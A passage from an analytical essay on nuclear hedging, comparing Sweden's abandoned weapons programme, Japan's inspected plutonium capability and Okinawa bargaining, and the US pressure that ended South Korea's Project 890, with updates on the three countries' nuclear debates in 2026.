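Cheap fuel came with contractual limits on Sweden, and it also removed the civilian reason for building the kind of reactor that a weapons programme needed. Keeping the option would have meant funding it as a military project when the services were already competing for money. Jonter counts this tension between civilian nuclear power and freedom of action among the main causes of the reversal. A hedge attached to a civilian industry is cheaper, but it then depends on that industry's economics, which a foreign supplier may be able to change.

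Sweden relied on the United States for weapons as well. In the late 1950s it gained permission to buy and manufacture American missile systems, which gave American officials leverage when they urged it to stay non-nuclear. By 1960 they firmly opposed a Swedish bomb because they feared that if a peaceful democracy like Sweden acquired nuclear weapons, many more countries would follow.

### A protection that Sweden presumed

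Sweden could more easily do without the bomb if it expected American help in a war, and it had some grounds to expect it. ICDS's *Small States Series. Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026) recounts that Sweden, while publicly neutral, cooperated covertly with the United States and other Western countries in case an enemy ignored its neutrality. A 1960 US National Security Council document called for the United States to be ready to help Sweden, acting with NATO or the UN, if the Soviet bloc attacked that country alone.

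Sources disagree on whether Washington ever told Stockholm this. OSW writes that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. Jonter finds no evidence that the United States communicated its intention to the Swedish government. In his account, the Swedish military command sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. Jonter's account is safer to rely on because he works from the documents, while OSW cites none for its claim. The sentence he quotes from the 1960 document also does not mention nuclear weapons.

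Even if the belief was wrong, it made it easier for officers and the Conservative Party to drop their support for a Swedish bomb. It also illustrates Switzer's objection to sorting states by whether they have a protector, because some Swedish leaders behaved as though Sweden had a formal guarantee when it had none.

### The treaty and the weight of each cause

When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968, it was mostly confirming a decision it had already made. Erlander had begun to doubt the case for the bomb in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that having it would make Sweden more vulnerable. Public opinion, the armed forces and the reactor programme had also shifted before the treaty existed.

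Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010) lists stronger international norms against proliferation among the causes of the reversal, along with public opposition, the conflict with civilian nuclear power and American pressure. In his 2019 article, Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. Narang instead gives the most weight to the disagreement among Swedes.

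Jonter is probably right that Erlander mattered, but Erlander mattered mainly because he delayed the decision. The delay led to restraint because public opinion, costs and American policy were all turning against the bomb. If the Soviet Union had looked much more threatening in 1965 than in 1955, the same delay might have left Sweden closer to a weapon and more willing to build it.

Jonter judged in 2010 that by 1968 the programme could have produced weapons within a few years, which is at the slow end of Levite's range for a hedging state. Sweden still had no reprocessing plant, no secure supply of heavy water and no finished system for delivering a weapon. What was left of the programme ended in 1972.

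### What hedging won for Sweden

There is little evidence that Sweden won concessions by hedging. It is not among the seven countries in Volpe's study of nuclear bargaining, and Jonter describes no occasion when Sweden offered restraint in exchange for something. An open bargain with Washington would also have been hard to reconcile with neutrality, because Sweden would have been asking one side in the Cold War for favours.

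Sweden received the missile agreement, which looks most like a concession, before American opposition to a Swedish bomb had hardened, and the agreement gave Washington influence over Stockholm. The price cut on enriched uranium also applied to other buyers. American officials thought that defending Sweden would serve their own interests, and if they never told the Swedes this, protection can hardly have been a reward for restraint.

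The clearer gains from freedom of action were at home. The policy held the Social Democrats together during a quarrel that Erlander feared could split them, and it kept the weapons option available in case the future became more dangerous. It may also have made Soviet planners more cautious, but Jonter offers no evidence of this.

### From weapons research to test monitoring

While FOA kept the option open, Swedish diplomats worked to limit nuclear weapons everywhere. In January 1957, the month Sweden took a seat on the UN Security Council, it proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. After Erlander changed his mind, he and Undén made disarmament part of Sweden's security policy. Undén put the sociologist and diplomat Alva Myrdal in charge, and from 1962 Sweden was an active member of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the superpowers negotiated. Myrdal shared the Nobel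 Peace Prize in 1982. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013) attributes Sweden's standing to technical competence as well as to its politicians and diplomats.

That competence counted most in the effort to ban nuclear tests. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered the atmosphere, space and the sea but left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Seismology could reduce the need for inspections, because instruments can record a test from thousands of kilometres away. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart by their wave patterns, though this is harder for small events.

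FOA ran a seismic observatory at Hagfors, in western Sweden. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share and analyse seismic data. Ola Dahlman, a seismologist at FOA, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996. It ran large international trials, and its work became the basis for the seismic part of the monitoring system under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. OSW notes that FOA's successor, FOI, still takes part in that system.

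Sweden thus used technical skill to influence rules for weapons it did not have, which is roughly what some governments now hope to do with institutes that test AI models. It is less certain that the skill came from hedging. The protection programme did pay FOA to study other countries' nuclear weapons, and the same institute later ran the seismic work. But Norway, which had no weapons programme, also became a leader in detecting nuclear tests. Swedish experts helped design ways to verify a test ban, but they could not make the nuclear powers accept one, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

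Before Sweden accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, its nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter to investigate the country's old weapons research. The inspectorate added his study of the civilian company to Sweden's declaration to the IAEA to show that the weapons research had ended. Jonter also wrote a guide for other states that wanted to conduct a similar survey.

### Sweden's nuclear debate since it joined NATO

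Sweden joined NATO in March 2024 and came under the alliance's nuclear protection, which depends mainly on the United States. It does not host nuclear weapons in peacetime, but this is a policy choice rather than a legal ban, according to *Nordic Nukes*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to the same analysis, the American threat in 2026 to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, by force damaged Nordic trust in American protection.

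A public argument began on 10 January 2026, when the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article saying that Sweden had to discuss nuclear weapons of its own. Wennstrom, a columnist who wants to revive the 1960s programme, recalls that people found the idea almost too bizarre to contemplate when he first proposed it. Later in January, the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, confirmed that Sweden was in early talks with France and Britain (Breaking Defense, *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation*, 2026). In February the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime.

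Voters are about as opposed to a Swedish bomb as they were in 1965. OSW reports a January poll by Novus in which 17% supported developing one and 68% were against. They were more evenly divided over hosting American nuclear weapons, which 41% supported and 55% opposed.

The government has looked for a second protector instead. In March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed "forward deterrence", which would involve European partners more closely in France's nuclear strategy. According to *Nuclear Past and Present of Scandinavia*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, Sweden was among the first eight countries to join, and a joint French-Swedish steering group first met on 23 April. At the end of August, Sweden agreed to buy four French frigates for 47 billion kronor. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Macron i Sverige* reported that the two countries' leaders would also sign a separate defence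 cooperation agreement, whose contents were not public.

From 16 to 18 November, Rafale fighters from France's strategic air forces trained with Swedish Gripens in northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* calls this the first joint exercise under forward deterrence and says it did not involve nuclear weapons. The policy is likely to continue. Kristersson's bloc lost its majority in the September election, but parliament gave him another term on 30 November, and Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) reports that Jonson stays on as defence minister.

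Sweden would now need much longer to build a bomb than it would have in 1968. It still has three nuclear power plants and a factory that assembles reactor fuel, but it does not enrich uranium. CSIS expects that an independent production chain would require decades of investment, withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a political consensus that no Nordic country has.

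## Japan, which kept its capability under inspection

Unlike Sweden, which worked on a weapon but never finished the fuel plants it needed, Japan built fuel plants and accumulated a large stock of plutonium, all of it open to international inspectors. No Japanese government since 1945 has decided to build a bomb. Japan is also the best-known case of an ally that seems to have gained something from latency. The United States returned Okinawa in 1972, after years of talks in which Japan's prime minister hinted at going nuclear.

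### Okinawa and the nuclear hint

When the occupation of Japan ended in 1952, the United States kept control of the Bonin Islands and the Ryukyus, which include Okinawa and its large American bases. In 1957 the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, asked for the islands back and told his cabinet that Japan could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence. But Japan had only just started a nuclear energy programme, which depended on American help. Volpe, who traced the later talks over the islands through declassified American records, found no sign that the Eisenhower administration worried about a Japanese bomb. In the security treaty of 1960, Kishi won an explicit American promise to defend Japan, but he did not get either island group back.

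Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister in November 1964, made the same demand from a stronger position. Japan had decided in June of that year to acquire a commercial reprocessing plant, and China had tested its first bomb in October. Within weeks of taking office, Sato privately told the American ambassador that Japan could easily build nuclear weapons and that having them was "only common sense".

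Sato was more careful at the White House in January 1965. He raised China's bomb, then the islands, then China again, until the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked how the subjects were connected. Sato answered that one might argue that Japan should have the bomb if China did, but quickly added that this was not Japan's policy. He didn't promise restraint, and he went home without any concessions. But American officials now doubted that Japan's dependence on trade would keep it non-nuclear for good. They wanted to settle the disputes in the alliance and bring Japan into the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty.

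In Volpe's account, the treaty gave Japan an assurance it could bargain with. Joining would open every Japanese nuclear plant to inspection and give other governments clear grounds for sanctions if Japan broke its word. Sanctions would have hurt because Japan depended on importing fuel and food and exporting manufactured goods, and it had far less control over chip-making materials than it has now. Sato's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) owed much of its dominance to economic growth, so a breach would also have hurt its leaders politically.

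Japan held back this promise. In March 1967 Foreign Minister Takeo Miki said Japan would make no further commitment until the United States gave up the islands. That November, Sato warned President Johnson that mistakes in handling the question could have "undesirable consequences". Johnson agreed to return the Bonins and to keep discussing Okinawa. In December Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles to the Diet, Japan's parliament: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Two months later he made the principles conditional on the American alliance keeping Japan safe. Japan did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature that summer.

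Sato tried again with the Nixon administration. In January 1969 he told the departing American ambassador that the three principles were "nonsense". In August his foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, told Washington that Japan would sign the treaty only after a deal on Okinawa. Nixon agreed in November to return the island, and Japan signed in February 1970.

While Sato was hinting at a bomb, scholars working in secret for his government were studying whether to build one. They advised against it in a two-part report dated 1968 and 1970. As Volpe summarises this and other studies of the time, trading partners might impose sanctions, the United States might withdraw its protection, and an island country with its people crowded into a few cities would struggle to build a force that could survive a first strike. Japan therefore had more to gain from hinting at a bomb than from planning to build one.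 For the hint to work, Washington only had to believe that Japan might want a bomb later, and American intelligence analysts reported roughly that in 1968.

### Would Okinawa have come back anyway?

American records contain good evidence that the United States would have returned Okinawa whatever Japan did about nuclear weapons. In April 1967 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that policy towards the Ryukyus, which include Okinawa, was close to becoming unworkable. That November the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Sato that the islands "were bound to revert to Japan" and that the open question was the bases. From 1970 either government could end the security treaty on a year's notice, so a quarrel over Okinawa put every American base in Japan at risk.

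Besides the non-nuclear promise, Washington wanted to keep its bases on Okinawa and have Japan spend more on regional security and limit its textile exports. It also got a concession that Sato hid from the public. The Japan Times (2017) reported on a declassified document confirming that, shortly before the 1969 accord, Japan agreed to let the United States bring nuclear weapons to Okinawa, contrary to Sato's third principle.

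Nixon also cared little for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He had ordered officials not to press other countries to join it, and in January 1972 he advised Sato to take his time over ratification to keep China worried. He would hardly have encouraged this delay if he had agreed to return Okinawa mainly in exchange for a promise of nuclear restraint.

Volpe answers some of these objections. Nixon's secretary of state told Aichi that the president did want Japan to sign, and American analysts warned in January 1969 that failure over Okinawa might turn Japan towards nuclear arms. Kishi had also made the same demand earlier, without any fuel technology, and failed. But Japan's economy had grown enormously since then, and the Vietnam War had changed Okinawa's value to the Pentagon, so comparing the two attempts cannot isolate the effect of nuclear technology.

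Two details fit Volpe's theory poorly. Johnson gave up the Bonins before Sato had promised anything, which Volpe himself finds surprising. Japan also had no commercial reprocessing plant during the talks, only small amounts of plutonium separated in laboratories and a French design for a plant that it began to build in 1971. Volpe counts this as enough because Japan was very likely to succeed, though he does not count South Korea's French contracts of 1975 as enough. The hint probably brought the islands back sooner and on better terms, but the records do not show that the United States would have kept them without it.

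Japan's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1976 also has several explanations. In Volpe's account, Diet members obtained a renewed commitment to the security treaty from Henry Kissinger in 1975 in return for putting the NPT to a vote. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study of the aftermath of India's 1974 nuclear test, gives more weight to threats by the United States and Canada, which hardened their policies after the test. Samuels and Schoff (2013) note that before Japan ratified, Washington gave it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel.

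### How Japan won American consent to reprocess

That latitude came into question almost at once. Japan's reactors ran largely on American-supplied fuel, which gave the United States a say over reprocessing. In 1977 Japan completed a pilot-scale reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, just as President Carter adopted a policy of discouraging plutonium fuel everywhere. Carter wanted Japan to delay starting the plant. An American government paper released by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, attributes the dispute to the plant's completion coinciding with the new policy.

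Japan based its case on its need for energy. According to the same paper, it relied on Middle Eastern oil states for 75% of its energy resources, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had shown how vulnerable this made it. Costello reports that the prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, called the matter a "life or death" issue. In *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) reminded the secretary of state that the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, had described it as the most critical issue between the two countries. By then, a joint technical group had spent two weeks in Japan looking for ways to run the plant that both governments could accept. Mansfield persuaded Carter to give way for the sake of the relationship, according to declassified documents described by Kyodo (2003).

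The resulting agreement allowed Tokai to process up to 99 tons of spent fuel. Japan would store the plutonium for the first two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two governments later extended the arrangement to April 1981.

Carter's officials remained divided over what to allow after that. A National Security Council memo quoted by the History News Network warned that Japan's planned plants would "more than swamp" world demand for plutonium and leave tons of surplus by 2000. Other officials wanted to give Japan general permission, and the Reagan administration adopted their position, as the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) recounts. The 1988 cooperation agreement formally replaced case-by-case American approval with thirty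 years' advance consent for Japan to reprocess American-supplied fuel at agreed plants. The agreement has stayed in force since its first term ended in 2018, but either government can now end it on six months' notice.

These records contain no sign that Japan threatened to build a bomb to get its way at Tokai. It had ratified the treaty the year before, and Mansfield argued that a refusal would damage the alliance. Japan ended up with far more capability than it had when it bargained for Okinawa. It had given its assurance first and expanded its capability afterwards, the order Volpe's theory favours.

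### The plutonium stock and the Rokkasho plant

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). More than three-quarters of it is abroad, held by the British and French companies that reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract.

| Location | End of 2024 (tonnes) | End of 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
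| United Kingdom | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| France | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Total | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025. Its domestic stock rose because 1.3 tonnes of plutonium came back from France in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, for two reactors at Takahama. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, so Japan's domestic stock amounts to more than 1,200 significant quantities. Britain, France, Russia and the United States, which have nuclear weapons, hold much more. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other countries without nuclear weapons that report under the same guidelines, held almost none at home at the end of 2024.

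In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had stayed in peaceful use. The Cabinet Office also publishes more than the guidelines require. But Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that since 2022 the figures have combined the holdings of different operators and become harder to follow.

Officially, Japan holds no plutonium without a specific purpose. In July 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the stock, which Reuters linked to Chinese and American pressure. Burr's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* gives a total of about 48 tonnes for 2017. The reduction has been slow. A large part of the problem is at Rokkasho, a village in the far north of Japan's main island, where a much bigger reprocessing plant has been under construction since 1993. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated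 postponements, according to a Japan Times article republished by nuclear-news as *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

NEI Magazine's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025) explains that reducing the plutonium stock depends on the reprocessing plant and on a MOX fuel factory being built beside it. The factory would turn plutonium into fuel, but the reprocessing plant would separate several more tonnes a year at full output. The stock will therefore fall only if reactors burn plutonium in MOX fuel faster than the plant separates it, and in 2025 no reactor loaded any new plutonium.

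### Why estimates of breakout time differ

In 1965 American officials thought that Japan could test a nuclear device as early as 1971. By 1999 American military intelligence estimated that Japan would need a year to build a crude one. Journalists often say that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from the bomb, which Fuhrmann calls a bit of an exaggeration. Japan's progress explains some of the difference between these estimates, but most of the disagreement today is about what the estimate should include.

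Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon are short if they cover one crude device made from plutonium it already has, and much longer if they cover a deterrent that an enemy would take seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* lists several things Japan appeared to lack for such a deterrent: expertise in bomb design, reliable delivery vehicles, intelligence work to protect and conceal the weapons, and somewhere to test them.

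The size of Japan's plutonium stock can be a misleading guide to how quickly it could build a bomb. The plutonium held in Britain and France would not be available at short notice, and the rest is under safeguards. Taking that would probably alert other governments within weeks, while Japan still had no weapon and depended on imported uranium. Analysts who assume that Japan would need secrecy therefore give longer estimates than those who assume it would openly leave the treaty in an emergency. Both kinds of estimate usually leave out the time the government would take to decide to build a bomb.

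### The domestic actors who could block a bomb

Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, argues that the hard part for Japan would be deciding to build nuclear weapons. A veto player is anyone who must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, the less likely a radical change becomes, even if the top leader wants it.

Early nuclear programmes had few veto players, even in democracies, because the national leader usually controlled a secretive atomic agency directly. India's programme still worked this way in 1998. In a shorter version of his argument for Harvard's Belfer Center, Hymans notes that the newly elected prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, could decide secretly and alone to bring nuclear weapons into the arsenal. Japan, by contrast, has gained veto players since the 1950s. The economy ministry sets energy strategy, and private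 companies own most of the plants but need the cooperation of local governments. The ministry also controlled licensing when Hymans wrote, but an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority took that over in September 2012, adding another body that could refuse. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would need many of these actors to agree. Hymans concludes that Japan could not build one quickly or secretly, and that foreign governments would have time to intervene.

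The same actors can also block a decision to give up plutonium. Hymans expected Japan to find abandoning its fuel programme about as hard as arming. He wrote soon after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when many people expected Japan to give up nuclear power. Fifteen years later, no government has cancelled Rokkasho, so this part of his argument has held up well.

Hymans's argument is weaker for emergencies. If the United States left the alliance or a neighbour attacked, actors who normally disagree might all agree. He allows for this but considers it a "perfect storm". Some nuclear decisions also need very few people. Sato could consent in secret to American weapons on Okinawa because the decision required no Japanese plant, licence or budget.

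### A hedge or an energy policy

Narang puts Japan first among his insurance hedgers. Samuels and Schoff also argue that it hedges, pointing to a 2012 change to the country's basic atomic energy law that added national security to its aims. Fuhrmann quotes a former defence minister who credited Japan's latency with "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. The economics of plutonium are another reason to suspect hedging. An American memo from the years of the Tokai dispute, released by the National Security Archive, cited private Japanese forecasts as confirmation that commercial plutonium was uneconomic even for a country so short of energy.

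Some evidence suggests that Japan's reprocessing programme is an energy policy rather than a nuclear hedge. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission proposed reprocessing and breeder reactors, which were meant to produce more fuel than they used, in 1956, eight years before China's first nuclear test. American intelligence at first found no sign of a military purpose. The government's nuclear white paper of June 2026, summarised in Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, still defends reprocessing as a way to rely less on foreign resources amid worries about the Middle East. The Commission adds that reprocessing cuts the volume of the most radioactive waste to about a quarter. Llewelyn Hughes, in *Why Japan will not go nuclear (yet)*, found negligible support in Japan for an independent deterrent. Hymans suggests that the apparent hedge may be left over from old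 choices that nobody now has the power to reverse.

On Bowen and Moran's three kinds of evidence, Japan looked much more like a hedger under Sato than it has since. The programme is civilian, declared and inspected. Japan's diplomats answer foreign worries with data, and in 2018 they promised to reduce the plutonium stock. Leaders' statements at home are more mixed, but most leaders have renounced the bomb. The fuel programme is best understood as an energy policy that has lost much of its economic justification, and that some politicians also value as insurance. They could benefit from it as a hedge without having designed it as one, since Levite's definition includes states that only appear to keep the option open.

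### The argument over the principles since 2025

The current debate in Japan is mostly about the third principle, which bars nuclear weapons from the country. Before she became prime minister in October 2025, Sanae Takaichi wanted to revise it. In December an official who advises her on security caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said in July 2026 that Japan could not avoid discussing nuclear weapons (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The same article cites an April poll by the *Asahi Shimbun* in which 75% wanted to keep the principles and 21% wanted to revise them.

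Much of the pressure comes from a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing for submarines and expects to deploy after 2032. Submarines carrying it could call at the American base at Yokosuka. In June the LDP's junior coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, proposed a "realistic review" of the ban to make American protection more effective. The prime minister's office had asked the party to go further than the LDP could, according to a *Mainichi Shimbun* report relayed in Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026).

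Japan has made an exception to this principle before. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for Chinese state media, reports that a Japanese foreign ministry panel confirmed a secret Cold War agreement that let American ships carrying nuclear weapons use Japanese ports. A revision would make a similar arrangement official. It would also tie Japan more closely to American nuclear weapons, which is a different course from preparing its own.

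Takaichi has kept her position vague. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August, she said that Japan was upholding the principles but did not promise that it would keep doing so. She told the Diet on 14 October that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the country's three main security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). In late November the LDP still planned to finish revising the documents by the end of the year. *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* (Rahman, 2026) reports that civil society groups had just given the defence ministry 47,000 signatures against the changes and against plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

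China treats the revision as a step towards a Japanese bomb. Lu calls it part of a "salami-slicing" of the post-war order, and an expert quoted by Sun (2026), in *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, says it would open the door to American nuclear weapons in Japan. In August China also raised the alarm about Japan's plutonium, according to WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan's 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026). These objections conflate two separate decisions. The cabinet can reword the ban on American weapons in a policy document, but it could not turn the plutonium into an arsenal without breaking a treaty while under inspection.

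The US government has said much less in public about the principles. It has an interest in a looser third principle, since the submarines calling at Yokosuka would be American, but it has usually opposed a Japanese bomb.

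## South Korea, whose ally stopped its programme

In the 1970s the United States let Japan run a reprocessing plant but forced South Korea to give up plans for a much smaller one. Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since 1961, had started a secret nuclear weapons project because he doubted that American troops would stay. South Korea still has no enrichment or reprocessing plant and is now negotiating with Washington for consent to have both.

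### Why Park wanted a weapons option

Park relied on American troops to deter North Korea. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to provide most of the soldiers for their own defence, a policy called the Nixon doctrine. The next year his administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, although South Koreans were still fighting beside Americans in Vietnam. Park objected strongly. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reports that he had already begun to doubt American promises after Washington reacted cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. When Nixon began his opening to China in 1971 without consulting Seoul, Park feared that the great powers would settle Korea's future without him.

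In early 1972 Park ordered Oh Won-chol, the official in charge of the defence industry, to obtain nuclear weapons technology, as Choi (2013) recounts in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*. By 1973 South Korea was discussing a reprocessing plant with France and reactors with Canada. In December 1974 Park authorised weapons design work within a military project code-named 890. South Vietnam collapsed four months later, which seemed to confirm his fears.

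The project was weak. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA report that describes the planning as "erratic, even haphazard". About fifty people worked on a warhead and made little apparent progress. Park made the decision alone after a vague briefing, and nobody wrote a study of the advantages and drawbacks of having nuclear weapons.

### How Washington stopped the French plant

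India's nuclear test in May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, made exporters more cautious. In July the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to build nuclear weapons. By November American intelligence knew about the negotiations with France. Park had reportedly told South Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. American analysts concluded in January 1975 that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

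Washington worried most about how South Korea's neighbours would react. In a 1975 White House staff memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott expected North Korea to ask its allies for a similar capability and thought China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory.

American diplomats approached the suppliers before they confronted Seoul. Canada made its sale of a power reactor conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea ratified in April 1975. A French official, Bertrand Goldschmidt, said that reprocessing sales brought in little money and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled and compensated the French company. But France would not cancel the sale, so the Americans had to persuade Park to do it.

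In June Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea was not developing nuclear weapons but would have to start if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection. In August the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told him that breaking the treaty would destroy the alliance. When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked ministers to cancel the French contract, they replied that the plant was for research and training and asked why Japan could have a larger one. The Americans answered that Japan had made its plans earlier, had a much bigger nuclear industry and did not border North Korea. Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

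In October an American official told South Korea's ambassador in Washington that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, two and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. The ambassador called this point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel, but it still refused to do so.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then decided to increase the pressure. On 9 December Philip Habib, a former ambassador to Seoul who knew Park well, met him in secret. Choi, who had no record of the conversation, thinks Habib may have threatened sanctions. HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that South Korea agreed to review the contract in January 1976, and that Kissinger and his Canadian counterpart agreed they had delivered a "knockout blow".

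Park still delayed. In May the new defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that the United States would review its support for South Korea unless Park gave up the plant. Choi finds that Seoul had cancelled the contract by mid-September, and Park suspended Project 890 in December. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008), a report on South Korean foreign ministry papers, dates the end of the effort to early 1976, but Park was only beginning to back down over the plant then.

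### Why the pressure worked

The United States had four instruments, each of which exploited something that South Korea needed from abroad.

| What South Korea needed | How the United States used it |
|---|---|
| Loans for reactors | Warned that Congress would block a loan for the Kori-2 power reactor if the French purchase went ahead |
| Reactor fuel | Claimed a veto over reprocessing any used fuel from American-supplied reactors, which Seoul accepted |
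| Other suppliers | Persuaded France to accept a cancellation and worked with Canada, which suspended talks on selling a research reactor |
| Military protection | Threatened to review its support and warned that breaking the treaty would end the alliance |

Park wanted a nuclear weapon in case American protection failed. The weapon was years away, but pursuing it put that protection at risk immediately. South Korea would have been most exposed after losing its ally and before completing a bomb. Its civilian reactors also gave Washington more to withhold. By 1978 South Korea had put about five billion dollars into light-water reactors, which the American government's export bank had largely financed.

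A patron that supplies both security and technology can therefore make an ally give up an option long before the option becomes useful. This is easier when the ally has little to withhold in return, and South Korean firms did not yet make the memory chips that American AI companies now depend on.

But a patron does not always win against an ally that depends on it. Japan also depended on the United States, yet it won American consent to run its Tokai plant. Japan's plant was already finished, while South Korea had only a contract, and American officials were more worried about plutonium on the Korean peninsula. The pressure on Seoul also needed French cooperation. A State Department cable from December 1975 shows that American officials tried to keep that cooperation by assuring France that they were not using the dispute to take its ordinary reactor sales.

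American pressure could remove the plant, but it could not change Park's reasons for wanting it. Lodal and Elliott had warned Kissinger of this in July 1975, noting that the United States could not give South Korea the long-term nuclear guarantees Seoul felt it needed.

### What Seoul got in return

The United States gave South Korea some reassurance. Schlesinger told Park that he foresaw no basic change in American troop levels until 1977, and the Ford administration worked to get military aid for South Korea through Congress. Washington also offered civilian nuclear cooperation and said it would support talks on a reprocessing plant that several countries in the region would share.

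The most visible reassurance came after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976. The officers were overseeing the trimming of a tree in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. American and South Korean troops went back to cut the tree down, with bombers and warships in support. Choi argues that this helped restore Park's confidence in the alliance and made it easier for him to cancel the French contract, which he did within a month.

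Choi concludes that South Korea succeeded in keeping the American military commitment. Hayes and Moon think that Park's strategy failed, because he gained little nuclear technology and lost the trust of American officials. Hayes and Moon have the stronger case for 1975 and 1976, because President Ford had not intended to cut troop numbers and so gave up little by promising not to.

Jimmy Carter had campaigned on withdrawing ground troops from South Korea, and within a week of taking office in January 1977 he ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons as well. South Korean officials and newspapers began talking about a bomb again. The CIA judged that this talk was meant to reassure the public and put pressure on Carter, and it found no evidence of renewed weapons design. Carter reversed the policy in 1979 after withdrawing 1,500 troops. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials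 had been working against the withdrawal for broader strategic reasons, not to prevent a South Korean bomb.

South Korea's most durable gain was the Combined Forces Command, which the allies set up in 1978. It placed South Korean forces under an American commander and made it almost certain that the United States would join any new Korean war from the start. Hayes and Moon count it among the reasons Park held back from building nuclear weapons, though he had suspended Project 890 more than a year before the command was set up. After Park's assassination in 1979, Chun Doo-hwan seized power and scrapped what remained of the nuclear and missile work to win President Reagan's support.

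### Hedge, secret programme or bargaining chip

Researchers disagree about what Park was trying to do. Narang classes South Korea among the states that hid a weapons programme, and Burr likewise describes Project 890 as "audacious and highly secret". According to the CIA's 1978 report, Park had decided in 1974 only to acquire the capacity to build bombs, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk", which is closer to a hedge. Choi, by contrast, calls the programme a "trump card" in negotiations with Washington, and Volpe writes that South Korea sought a plutonium capability to keep American troops from leaving.

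These descriptions fit different stages of the programme. Bargaining can hardly have been the main purpose in 1972, because the project was secret and so could not put pressure on anyone. Park may have wanted Washington to hear about it by late 1974, when he was reportedly telling journalists, but his officials kept denying any military purpose throughout 1975. He first openly linked the bomb to a demand in the *Washington Post* interview, after American diplomats had begun trying to stop the French sale. Choi himself says that Seoul changed its plan after the Americans discovered it.

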